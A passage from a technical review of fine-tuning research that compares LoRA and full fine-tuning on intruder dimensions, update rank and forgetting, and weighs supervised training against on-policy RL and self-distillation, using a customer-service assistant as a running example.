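In RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues also weakened a neighboring direction that came from pretraining, and forgetting rose. So the reduced forgetting from weakening intruders doesn't come from weakening strong directions in general. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting under LoRA.

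Xie and Alanwar instead amplified an adapter only in the matrices above the threshold, then only in those below it, adding the same total norm each time. On Mistral, at twice the normal strength, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. The corresponding increases in loss are 7.6 and 2.1 nats, a ratio of under four. Xie and Alanwar report a 240-fold difference because they compare perplexities, which are exponential in the loss. The differences were much smaller in Qwen and Llama, where perplexity rose about one and a half times as much in the first case as in the second.

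Intruders also build up when a model learns several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Every task added new intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. They did not scale down the intruders in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the buildup caused the losses. Low rank may not always lead to more forgetting, though. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly the same forgetting at ranks 1 to 32 when the tasks depend on sufficiently different directions.

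A company that teaches its assistant the order-number rule, then a returns form, then a friendlier tone could avoid accumulating intruder dimensions by keeping the three adapters separate. It would then need a way to choose among them, and no single adapter would contain all three behaviors.

### The size and location of the change

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how far the weights of Qwen3 models moved during reinforcement learning on math problems. Relative to the size of the original weights, full fine-tuning moved them about seven times as far as LoRA did. The figure is rough because it compares a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full fine-tuning with a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps of LoRA.

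Neither the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, nor the output layer, which turns such lists into token probabilities, had an adapter, so LoRA left both unchanged. In relative terms, full fine-tuning changed the embedding layer about a quarter as much as the MLP layers, and the output layer about 43% as much.

The fully fine-tuned model also became much worse at solving competition problems through long reasoning. Its score on AIME, a difficult math exam, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, while a LoRA model of the same size scored 46.7%. Verma attributes the drop to the changes in the embedding and output layers.

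That explanation is possible, but the weights alone can't confirm it. The fully fine-tuned model had trained for twice as many steps as the LoRA model, and its other layers had changed too. A direct test would be to copy the original embedding and output layers back into the fully fine-tuned model and repeat the exam. This would need no further training, but Verma does not report trying it.

The result also shows that the size of a weight change is a poor indicator of its effect. The fully fine-tuned model's exam score halved, even though no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix.

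### High-rank changes after training on procedures

*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* uses weight analysis to explain why LoRA scored so much lower than full fine-tuning on three customer-service procedures. Dennis and colleagues decomposed the change that full fine-tuning made to each of 252 matrices per model:

| | Travel booking, 3B model | Zoom support, 8B model | Insurance claims, 8B model |
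|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effective rank | 888 | 761 | 1,026 |
| Squared norm captured at rank 16 | 16.6% | 20.9% | 14.4% |
| Squared norm captured at rank 128 | 42.5% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| The same at rank 128, MLP matrices only | 27–30% | 36–44% | 26–36% |

The overall averages are higher than the MLP figures partly because they include some small attention matrices. In the travel model, two of the seven kinds of matrix have a maximum rank of 256, so 128 directions are half of the most they can have.

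Dennis and colleagues argue that better tuning could not fix LoRA, because even a perfect rank-128 adapter would leave out about half or more of the weight change that full fine-tuning makes. This is correct if the adapter has to copy that change. But LoRA only has to produce the same behavior, and a different weight change might do that with fewer directions.

The analysis also lacks a comparison with a task that LoRA learns well, but Shuttleworth and colleagues provide one. When they fully fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the weight change had an effective rank above 400, in a model whose internal vectors have 768 entries. Yet a rank-1 adapter reached 86.8% accuracy on that task, against 87.5% for full fine-tuning. The refusal experiments by Xue and Mirzasoleiman showed the same pattern. Full fine-tuning seems to make high-rank changes whether or not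 the task requires them.

The rank also doesn't clearly follow the complexity of the procedure. Insurance claims, the longest procedure, has a higher effective rank than Zoom support. But travel booking is no longer than Zoom support, and its MLP changes use about 65% of the maximum rank, compared with 33% to 46% for insurance. Rounding error may explain some of the travel model's higher rank, because the team trained it in 16-bit precision, and rounding adds small errors in every direction.

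### Cutting an update down

A better test is to remove part of the update and run the model again. Sun and Troitskii (2026) did this in *Shortcuts in the Tail* with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, fully fine-tuned on classification tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The updates were high-rank, with no obvious break between strong and weak directions. Keeping only the strongest 5% to 20% of directions lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

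The trimmed models also relied less on shortcuts, such as treating a comment as toxic because it mentions a particular group. The accuracy gap between cases where the shortcut works and cases where it fails shrank by 23% to 68%. Part of this reduction may come from moving the model back toward its original weights. Keeping the weakest directions instead made accuracy collapse sooner, and keeping a random selection gave results in between.

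Much of a high-rank update can therefore be unnecessary, at least for classification. The result doesn't show that rank 128 would be enough for a procedure. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 10% of the directions in a typical large matrix is about 358.

A low-rank approximation can also keep most of an update's squared norm and still lose the behavior. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) describes networks that had learned an algorithm. Cutting their updates to rank 50 kept about 88% of the squared norm, but performance stayed at chance and began to recover only around rank 80 to 100. The remaining 12% held information the networks needed, even though a share of 43% could be enough for a different behavior.

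### Compressing trained adapters

In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) directly measured how much of an update a behavior needs. They trained LoRA adapters, compressed them without further training, and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on held-out examples.

For math problems, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per number in the adapter, which makes a file of about 2 megabytes, compared with about 80 for the same adapter in 16-bit precision. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version already specialized in math, needed 1.03 bits per number for the same data. The amount of information a behavior requires therefore depends on the original model as well as the training examples.

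They also found a clear case in which a closer copy of the weights behaved far worse. These are three ways of compressing the same rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B, which had raised its score on grade-school math by 61.5 points:

| Compression method | Bits per number | Relative weight error | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same precision for every row | 1.02 | 0.563 | 85.7% |
| Lowest weight error, may delete rows | 0.98 | 0.537 | 2.6% |
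| Lowest weight error, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.561 | 85.9% |

The second method deleted rows that contributed little to the weight error but a lot to the behavior. The share of squared norm has the same problem, because it also weights each direction only by its size.

A direction's strength doesn't show what it does either. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math questions with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Its score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%, then rose to 82.9% after they compressed the adapter. When they tested the directions separately, the strongest ones caused most of the damage, and those in the middle helped. In Sun and Troitskii's models, the unwanted behavior seemed to lie among the weakest directions.

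The strength of a direction also matters. Keeping only the strongest direction of a corrupted adapter gave a score of 42.8% at full precision and 83.2% at one bit per number. Rounding this coarsely weakens the update, and shrinking the direction without rounding gave most of the same improvement, so the direction seems to have been useful at a lower strength.

These experiments cover only LoRA adapters, and the file sizes depend on the compression methods David and colleagues chose. They don't measure how much of a full fine-tuning update a procedure needs.

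### The missing test for procedures

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning shows which layers changed, by how much, and how closely a low-rank matrix could approximate the change. To learn which part of the change produces a behavior, researchers have to alter that part and run the model again.

For travel booking, Dennis and colleagues could keep only the 128 strongest directions of the fully fine-tuned model's change in each weight matrix and repeat the 200 test conversations, but they do not report doing so. If task success stayed near full fine-tuning's 4.11, rank 128 would be enough for the procedure, and LoRA's score of 2.10 at that rank would reflect a failure of training.

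A large drop would show that this particular change depends on more than those 128 directions, but another rank-128 change might still work. The researchers could look for one by starting a LoRA adapter from the trimmed update and training it further.

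## Loss of earlier abilities by method and model size

Teaching an assistant to ask for order numbers may leave it worse at arithmetic or at summarizing long emails. The best-known finding about such losses is that LoRA causes fewer than full fine-tuning. That seems odd given the evidence that LoRA's intruder dimensions cause some forgetting, and newer experiments suggest that the finding depends on how researchers choose the learning rate. Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size, with some reporting that larger models forget more, others that they forget less, and others that size makes no consistent difference.

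### Learning-forgetting curves

A learning-forgetting curve plots each trained model's score on the new task against its score on tests of earlier abilities. Longer training usually raises the new-task score and lowers the score on earlier abilities, so the points for progressively longer runs form a curve.

One method has a better trade-off than another if its models learn the new task equally well but keep more of their earlier abilities. With many runs, researchers often plot only each method's Pareto frontier, which leaves out any model that another model trained by the same method beats on both the new task and earlier abilities.

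### Code and math results from 2024

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) drew such curves for Llama-2-7B. They trained it on question-and-answer pairs in programming or math, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with short programming problems or grade-school math problems, and retention with the model's average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

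The two subjects gave different results:

| Training | Passes through the data | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, LoRA rank 256 | 4 | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Code, full fine-tuning | 8 | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Math, LoRA rank 256 | 4 | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Math, full fine-tuning | 2 | 64.1% | 59.9% |

On code, the LoRA model matched full fine-tuning's best score and scored 18.5 points higher on earlier abilities. On math, the two models forgot the same amount, and the fully fine-tuned one learned slightly more. Biderman and colleagues cautiously concluded that LoRA may offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for math. Models trained with lower LoRA ranks learned less and generally forgot less, so a developer can use rank to balance learning against forgetting.

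They also continued the model's pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. After 20 billion tokens, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7% on the older tests and the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5%, a gap of 7.2 points. Comparing them at equal training length is misleading because full fine-tuning had also learned more by then, solving 26.3% of the programming problems against LoRA's 22.4%. After 4 billion tokens, the fully fine-tuned model already solved 21.8% of the problems and still scored 59.9% on the older tests. That is about 2 points below LoRA's score after 20 billion tokens, when LoRA had learned roughly as much.

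After training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, the fully fine-tuned model solved 29.3% of the math problems and the LoRA model solved 20.2%. Both scored about 62% on the tests of earlier abilities, so LoRA had no advantage on either measure.

In an experiment closer to behavioral fine-tuning, Biderman and colleagues trained the model on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of about 326,000 examples that includes conversations. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar chat quality, even at rank 16. On tests of earlier abilities, full fine-tuning scored highest after two passes through the data (66.0%, against 64.9% to 65.3% for LoRA) but lowest after six (62.1%, against 62.9% to 65.7%). The number of passes seems to matter at least as much here as the method.

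### A law linking forgetting to loss

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, proposed that forgetting depends almost entirely on how well a model has learned its new data. The experiments trained Llama 2 7B Chat on either instructions or recent news articles, using LoRA at ranks 8 to 256. The paper measured forgetting, F, as the fine-tuned model's loss on encyclopedia text, with the original model's predictions as the correct answers. F rises as the two models' predictions move apart.

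On both datasets, F rose in a nearly straight line as the fine-tuning loss L fell:

$$F = s - cL$$

Forgetting rose linearly as the loss on the new data fell. Each 0.1-nat drop in loss raised forgetting by 0.17 nats for instructions and 0.11 nats for news (slopes of 1.73 and 1.06). This linear fit explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on instructions and 97.4% on news. A more complicated formula, based on the number of trained parameters and weight updates instead of the loss, explained 96.0% and 97.7%. Larger adapters and longer runs therefore caused more forgetting mainly because they learned the new data better. Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer cannot avoid forgetting by stopping early or by training fewer parameters.

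Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that its accuracy doesn't show. After 200 updates on the instruction data, the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of the questions. It had gained almost as many correct answers as it had lost.

The training also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The original model refused 32 of 50, the model trained on news refused 24, and the model trained on instructions refused 16. Both trained models used rank-8 adapters, the smallest in the study. Training on instructions harmed reasoning less than training on news did, but it reduced refusals more, perhaps because it taught the model to comply with requests. A company that tests only general abilities could miss this drop in refusals.

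The straight line comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would follow the same line. When Kalajdzievski tested the fits on other fine-tuning methods and on very different numbers of trained parameters, the straight line tended to underestimate forgetting.

### Trying lower learning rates

Biderman and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, then used the one that gave the best score on the new task. This is a natural choice, but it ignores forgetting. Suppose a company trains its assistant three times and gets these invented results:

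| Method | Learning rate | Asks for the order number | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Best for learning the rule | 93% | 80% |
| Full fine-tuning | Best for learning the rule | 96% | 74% |
| Full fine-tuning | Lower | 94% | 82% |

Full fine-tuning at the lower learning rate learns more than LoRA and forgets less. The company will miss this if it compares only the runs at the best learning rates, where LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less.

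Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same math data as Biderman and colleagues, trying four learning rates each for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They also tested checkpoints saved during training. Full fine-tuning had a better Pareto frontier than LoRA for the trade-off between learning and forgetting. They found the same in a model of about 123 million parameters, where for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off than lower ones.

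They also reproduced the older result in their own runs. When they kept only the learning rate with the best math score for each method, LoRA again had lower math scores and higher general scores than full fine-tuning. When they compared runs at lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less. The two studies therefore agree on the results at the rate that is best for learning, but only the newer one also compares the methods at lower rates.

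The LoRA runs show how strongly the learning rate affects forgetting. When each used its best learning rate for math, the rank 64 adapter forgot more than the rank 256 adapter, although larger adapters usually forget more. Training at rank 256 had failed at the highest learning rate, so its best run used a lower one.

Liu and colleagues observe that higher learning rates cause much more forgetting, and they cite concurrent work by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Over-Training*, as consistent with this.

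The new result leaves the question open for code, however, because Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for math, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a slightly better trade-off with full fine-tuning. LoRA's 18.5-point advantage was on code. A lower learning rate might well shrink it, since Biderman and colleagues found two other learning rates at which full fine-tuning still reached at least 90% of its best programming score. But they do not report how much the model forgot at those rates on the tests used for the main comparison.

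Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, give another reason to doubt that LoRA is especially good at protecting a model from forgetting. They trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on legal instructions, using LoRA at several ranks. Lower ranks caused less forgetting but also weaker legal performance. Blending the weights of a fully fine-tuned model with the original weights had much the same effect. Both techniques reduced forgetting by limiting how much the model learned.

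A company that chooses its learning rate only by how often the assistant asks for the order number should therefore expect LoRA to forget less than full fine-tuning. If it also tries lower rates and tests unrelated skills, it may find a fully fine-tuned model that does better both at asking for the order number and at those other skills.

### The choice of optimizer

Liu and colleagues mainly studied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns each batch's errors into weight updates. They pretrained one small model with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and another with a newer optimizer called Muon. They fine-tuned both models with each optimizer on instructions, math and code. In all three cases, each model had the best trade-off when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it.

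To explain this, they estimate how much a change ΔW in one weight matrix harms the model's predictions on pretraining text:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2$$

Here x is the list of numbers that the matrix multiplies when the model processes that text, and 𝔼 is the average over the text. If x were always (1, 0), training could change the second column of W without affecting the model's predictions on old text, but changing the first column would affect them.

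AdamW produces models in which a relatively small share of the numbers in x are large, while Muon produces models that spread the same information more evenly. According to Liu and colleagues, each optimizer makes the kind of update that does the least harm to the models it produces. They prove a version of this under strong simplifying assumptions. They also remark, outside the theorem, that LoRA's product of two thin matrices cannot take the best form for either kind of model.

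A mismatched optimizer probably doesn't explain the older results. Biderman and colleagues used a variant of Lion, which Liu and colleagues place in the same family as AdamW.

### Why larger models can appear to forget more

The best-known evidence that forgetting grows with model size is *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They trained BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models' general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

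Their forgetting score is the percentage drop from the original result, averaged over the five stages. On general knowledge, it rose steadily with model size:

| Model size | Knowledge before | Knowledge after all five tasks | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

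Most of the questions had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. All four models ended near that level. The smallest had started only 2 points above it, so its score could not fall much, whereas the largest had started 8 points above it. Luo and colleagues suggest that the higher starting scores may explain the trend.

The reading test also offers four answers per question, and the scores there leave more room above chance. Subtracting 25 points from each score gives a rough measure of how much real ability each model kept:

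| Model size | Reading before | Reading after all five tasks | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 34% |

The largest model lost the least of its earlier abilities by this measure, and it had the highest final score in all three areas. Its reasoning score was 49.2% after all five tasks, higher than the smallest model's 47.4% before any of them. A company choosing between these two models would have little reason to prefer the smaller one for its retention.

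Kalajdzievski suggests instead that larger models forget more because they reach a lower loss on the new data. The scores on the new tasks support this only weakly. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 3-billion one on four of the five tasks, but mostly by about a point or less.

A model's earlier training may affect how much ability it loses more than its size does. Luo and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on 52,000 general instructions, on the same five tasks. LLaMA's reasoning score fell from 58.7% to 40.4%, while Alpaca's fell only from 60.1% to 53.7%. Mixing 10,000 of the general instructions into the new training data also reduced LLaMA's loss on one part of the knowledge test, where its score fell from 34.7% to 30% instead of 26.8%.

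### Evidence that size makes little difference

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2021) for the opposite view, that larger models forget less. It also cites Luo and colleagues for this, which must be a mistake, since their study reported more forgetting in larger models.

Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer chemistry questions, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between chemistry accuracy and forgetting was the same at all three sizes. Models reached high accuracy in chemistry only by losing a substantial part of their earlier abilities.

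This is a fairer test of size than a single run for each model, because it compares whole frontiers rather than results from one set of training settings. Luo and colleagues used one learning rate for all the BLOOMZ models. If that rate was higher than the larger models needed, it could have caused extra forgetting that had little to do with their size. The chemistry experiment covers only one task and one model family, though, and its largest model is less than five times the size of its smallest.

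### What a model can do and what it does by default

Most of these tests ask whether a model still gets the right answer. For a behavioral rule, it matters more whether the model still does the right thing without a reminder. CapTrack, a set of tests built from 28 existing benchmarks, separates three aspects of a model's performance:

- "Can" covers what the model is able to do when someone prompts it well, such as solving a math problem or understanding a document.
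- "Will" covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, and how long its replies are.
- "How" covers whether it carries out instructions correctly, including output formats, tool use and commitments made earlier in a conversation.

Calculating a partial refund belongs under "can", and returning the result in the format the company's software requires belongs under "how". The order-number rule belongs under "will", because the assistant must ask for the number without any instruction in the prompt.

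Thede and colleagues applied these tests to seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on legal or medical data. These are some of the average changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, relative to each original model's score:

| Aspect | What they measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge, math and coding | −4.3% | −11.3% | Little change |
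| Will | Share of the key points included | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Will | Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Will | Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| How | Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

In Llama and Gemma, default behavior changed more than knowledge. Qwen was steadier, but testing only knowledge would have missed problems there too. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

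Some of the changes under "will" may not be losses. A company might prefer shorter replies with fewer tables, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that the value of such a change depends on the application. They also tested incomplete requests by removing the end of a long prompt, including the question, and scoring how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. Gemma's score fell by 54.9%, but this may not be a loss either, because refusing can be sensible when the question is missing.

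Under matched training conditions, supervised fine-tuning caused an average drop of 12.7% in earlier abilities, compared with 2.7% for DPO. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning also restored some of the lost behavior. With Llama, for example, the share of key points included rose from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it.

The type of data had no such consistent effect. Replacing the legal mixture with general instructions made some losses of ability smaller and others larger. This is compatible with the benefit Luo and colleagues found from general instructions, because they added the instructions to narrow writing tasks, while half of the legal mixture was already general.

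CapTrack shows no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. Where a pattern did appear, smaller models usually forgot more than larger ones. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and math performance and the completeness of answers dropped mainly in small and medium-sized models.

The comparison between model sizes is also partly a comparison between model families. The largest models, at 70 and 80 billion parameters, include no Gemma model, and Gemma's default behavior changed the most. All seven models were also trained with the same settings, which may have suited some sizes better than others. Either problem could hide a real effect of size, but that effect is probably smaller than the effect of choosing Qwen over Gemma.

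### Repeated passes through the data

The number of training passes is easier to control than model size. O'Neill and colleagues studied repeated training on the same examples and found that after about two passes, models got worse at following general instructions without getting better at the task they were learning.

The math results from Biderman and colleagues show a similar pattern for full fine-tuning. Between the second and fourth passes through the training data, the math score rose by only 0.1 points, while the score on tests of earlier abilities fell by 0.9 points. By the sixteenth pass, the math score had dropped from 64.2% to 59.9%, and the score for earlier abilities had dropped from 59.0% to 55.9%.

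Two passes are not always enough, though. The rank-256 adapter kept improving at math until the eighth pass, and full fine-tuning on code gained 2.7 points between the fourth and eighth passes but lost 6.6 points on the older tests. A small dataset may also need more passes, because two passes through 500 conversations might give too few weight updates to teach the order-number rule. The company could save a checkpoint after every pass, run the same tests on each, and keep the earliest one that reliably asks for the order number.

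## Supervised and on-policy training in continual-learning experiments

Developers can protect a model's earlier abilities by using lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data, or by changing where the training responses come from. In 2025 and 2026, several teams reported that models forget much less when trained on their own responses (on-policy training) than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In November 2026, another team replied that models also forget little with SFT if developers choose its settings with retention in mind.

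### KL divergence

Much of the argument relies on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order of P and Q matters because the formula averages over P's responses. Researchers usually compare a model in training with a fixed reference, such as the original model. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses, and reverse KL over those of the model in training.

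Suppose the original assistant asks for the order number 20% of the time and starts discussing the refund 80% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the 20% to 90%, the two forms are:

- Forward: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 nats
- Reverse: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15 nats

| Fine-tuned assistant asks | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.36 | 1.15 |
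| 99% | 3.19 | 1.54 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1.61 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the new model's probability of giving one of the original model's common responses falls toward zero. Reverse KL gives no weight to responses the new model no longer produces. It is large when the new model often produces responses that were unlikely under the original.

### The case that small shifts protect a model

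*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use (turning a request into the right software call), and a robot model on picking up a can. RL used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. SFT on math and chemistry used correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and scores on unrelated tests. The unrelated scores barely changed as models learned the new task with RL, but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was math.

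To look for the cause, the team built a toy problem in which a small network had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0 and 4 were both correct for a picture of a 2. The network had also learned to recognize clothing, and the team measured forgetting by how much of that ability it lost. The forward KL between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one curve fitted both RL and SFT. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

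Two models can perform a new task equally well but differ in how far they have moved from the original model. Suppose the task is to ask for an order number, and the original model says "Could you give me your order number?" 15% of the time and "Order number, please" 5% of the time. A model that always asks, and keeps this three-to-one ratio, has a reverse KL of 1.61 nats from the original. A model that always says "Order number, please" has a reverse KL of 3.00 nats. A reward for asking favors neither wording, so RL tends to raise both in proportion, whereas SFT moves the model to whatever wording the demonstrations contain.

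Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this. Each RL update in effect discards failed responses and fits the model to the successful ones. Under simplifying assumptions, which neural networks do not generally satisfy, repeating this leads to the perfectly successful model with the smallest reverse KL from the original. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, but forward KL predicted forgetting best. Reverse KL did nearly as well in the toy problem (93%).

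In the toy problem, the network could also limit forgetting without on-policy training. It forgot less after SFT on labels chosen to minimize the KL shift than it did after RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. On this account, on-policy training helps because it tends to produce a small shift, and any other method that produces one should work as well.

### One peak or several

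Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, start from a puzzle. SFT minimizes the forward KL to the desired behavior, while RL with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL. Reverse KL lets a model concentrate on one cluster of responses and ignore others, so one might expect RL to forget more than SFT.

In a simulation of forgetting, responses are numbers on a line. Old knowledge is a bell curve centered at −3, and the new task is another centered at 3.5. A model that is a single bell curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL (supervised fine-tuning) and 0.70 under reverse KL (RL), so RL forgets slightly more in this case.

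The result reverses if the model starts with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a smaller one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the smaller peak to the new task and left the other almost intact. Forward KL also pulled probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the model with two peaks because it already produces many kinds of response. However, reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was further away.

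Their main experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks and tested it on the others, along with competition math and two safety tests. The SFT responses came from Llama-3.3-70B. These are the gains on the new task and the average losses elsewhere, in points (a negative loss is an improvement):

| Model and method | Instruction following: gain | Loss | General knowledge: gain | Loss | Number puzzles: gain | Loss |
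|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler RL algorithm, REINFORCE, usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. How recently the responses were generated mattered more. SFT on correct responses that the original model had written before training caused heavy forgetting. Generating new responses at the start of every pass let SFT reach a similar score on the new task with little or no forgetting.

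Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between forgetting and KL divergence from the original model. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after general-knowledge training on its own earlier responses and 11.9 after training on Llama's, although the KL shift was three times as large with Llama's responses. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign but does not fully explain forgetting.

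### Self-distillation from demonstrations

RL needs a reward, and many companies have only example conversations. A team that overlaps with the one behind *RL's Razor* proposed a way to train on-policy from examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call it self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. It relies on the fact that a model can often do a task once it has seen an example in its prompt. For the order-number rule, each training step would go like this:

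1. The assistant (the "student") reads a customer's message and writes a reply.
2. A copy of the assistant (the "teacher") gets the same message plus a demonstration of a good reply. At every point in the student's reply, it computes the probability it would give to each possible next token.
3. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
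4. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way, 1% to 5%, toward the student's.

If x is the message, c the demonstration, and y the student's reply, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the student and π<sub>φ</sub> is the teacher. This is the forward KL, with the teacher as the reference. The paper derives the method with the reverse KL but notes that the forward KL worked better, and its authors later confirmed that their experiments used the forward KL.

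Unlike RL, SDFT can teach the rule to an assistant that never asks for the order number. The teacher is given a reply that starts with that question, so it assigns high probability to asking it at the start of the student's reply. The student learns from those probabilities even though it wrote something else.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to be a good teacher when given a matching demonstration in its prompt, at least for tool use. It solved 100% of the examples with the demonstration and 42% without it. Its responses as a teacher were also closer to the original model's than those of a model trained with SFT (0.68 versus 1.26 nats).

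The researchers trained this model on three tasks and measured its earlier abilities with six standard tests, on which it had averaged 65.5%:

| New task | Before training | SFT: new task | SFT: earlier abilities | SDFT: new task | SDFT: earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

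They also trained one model on all three tasks in turn. The model kept each skill while learning the next with SDFT, but with SFT it lost much of each skill as soon as training moved to the next task.

SDFT's performance depends on model size, because the teacher has to understand the demonstration. In chemistry, it did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It took about four times as long as SFT. It also worked poorly for large changes in how a model writes, such as teaching an ordinary chat model to reason at length before answering.

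### The reply from better-tuned SFT

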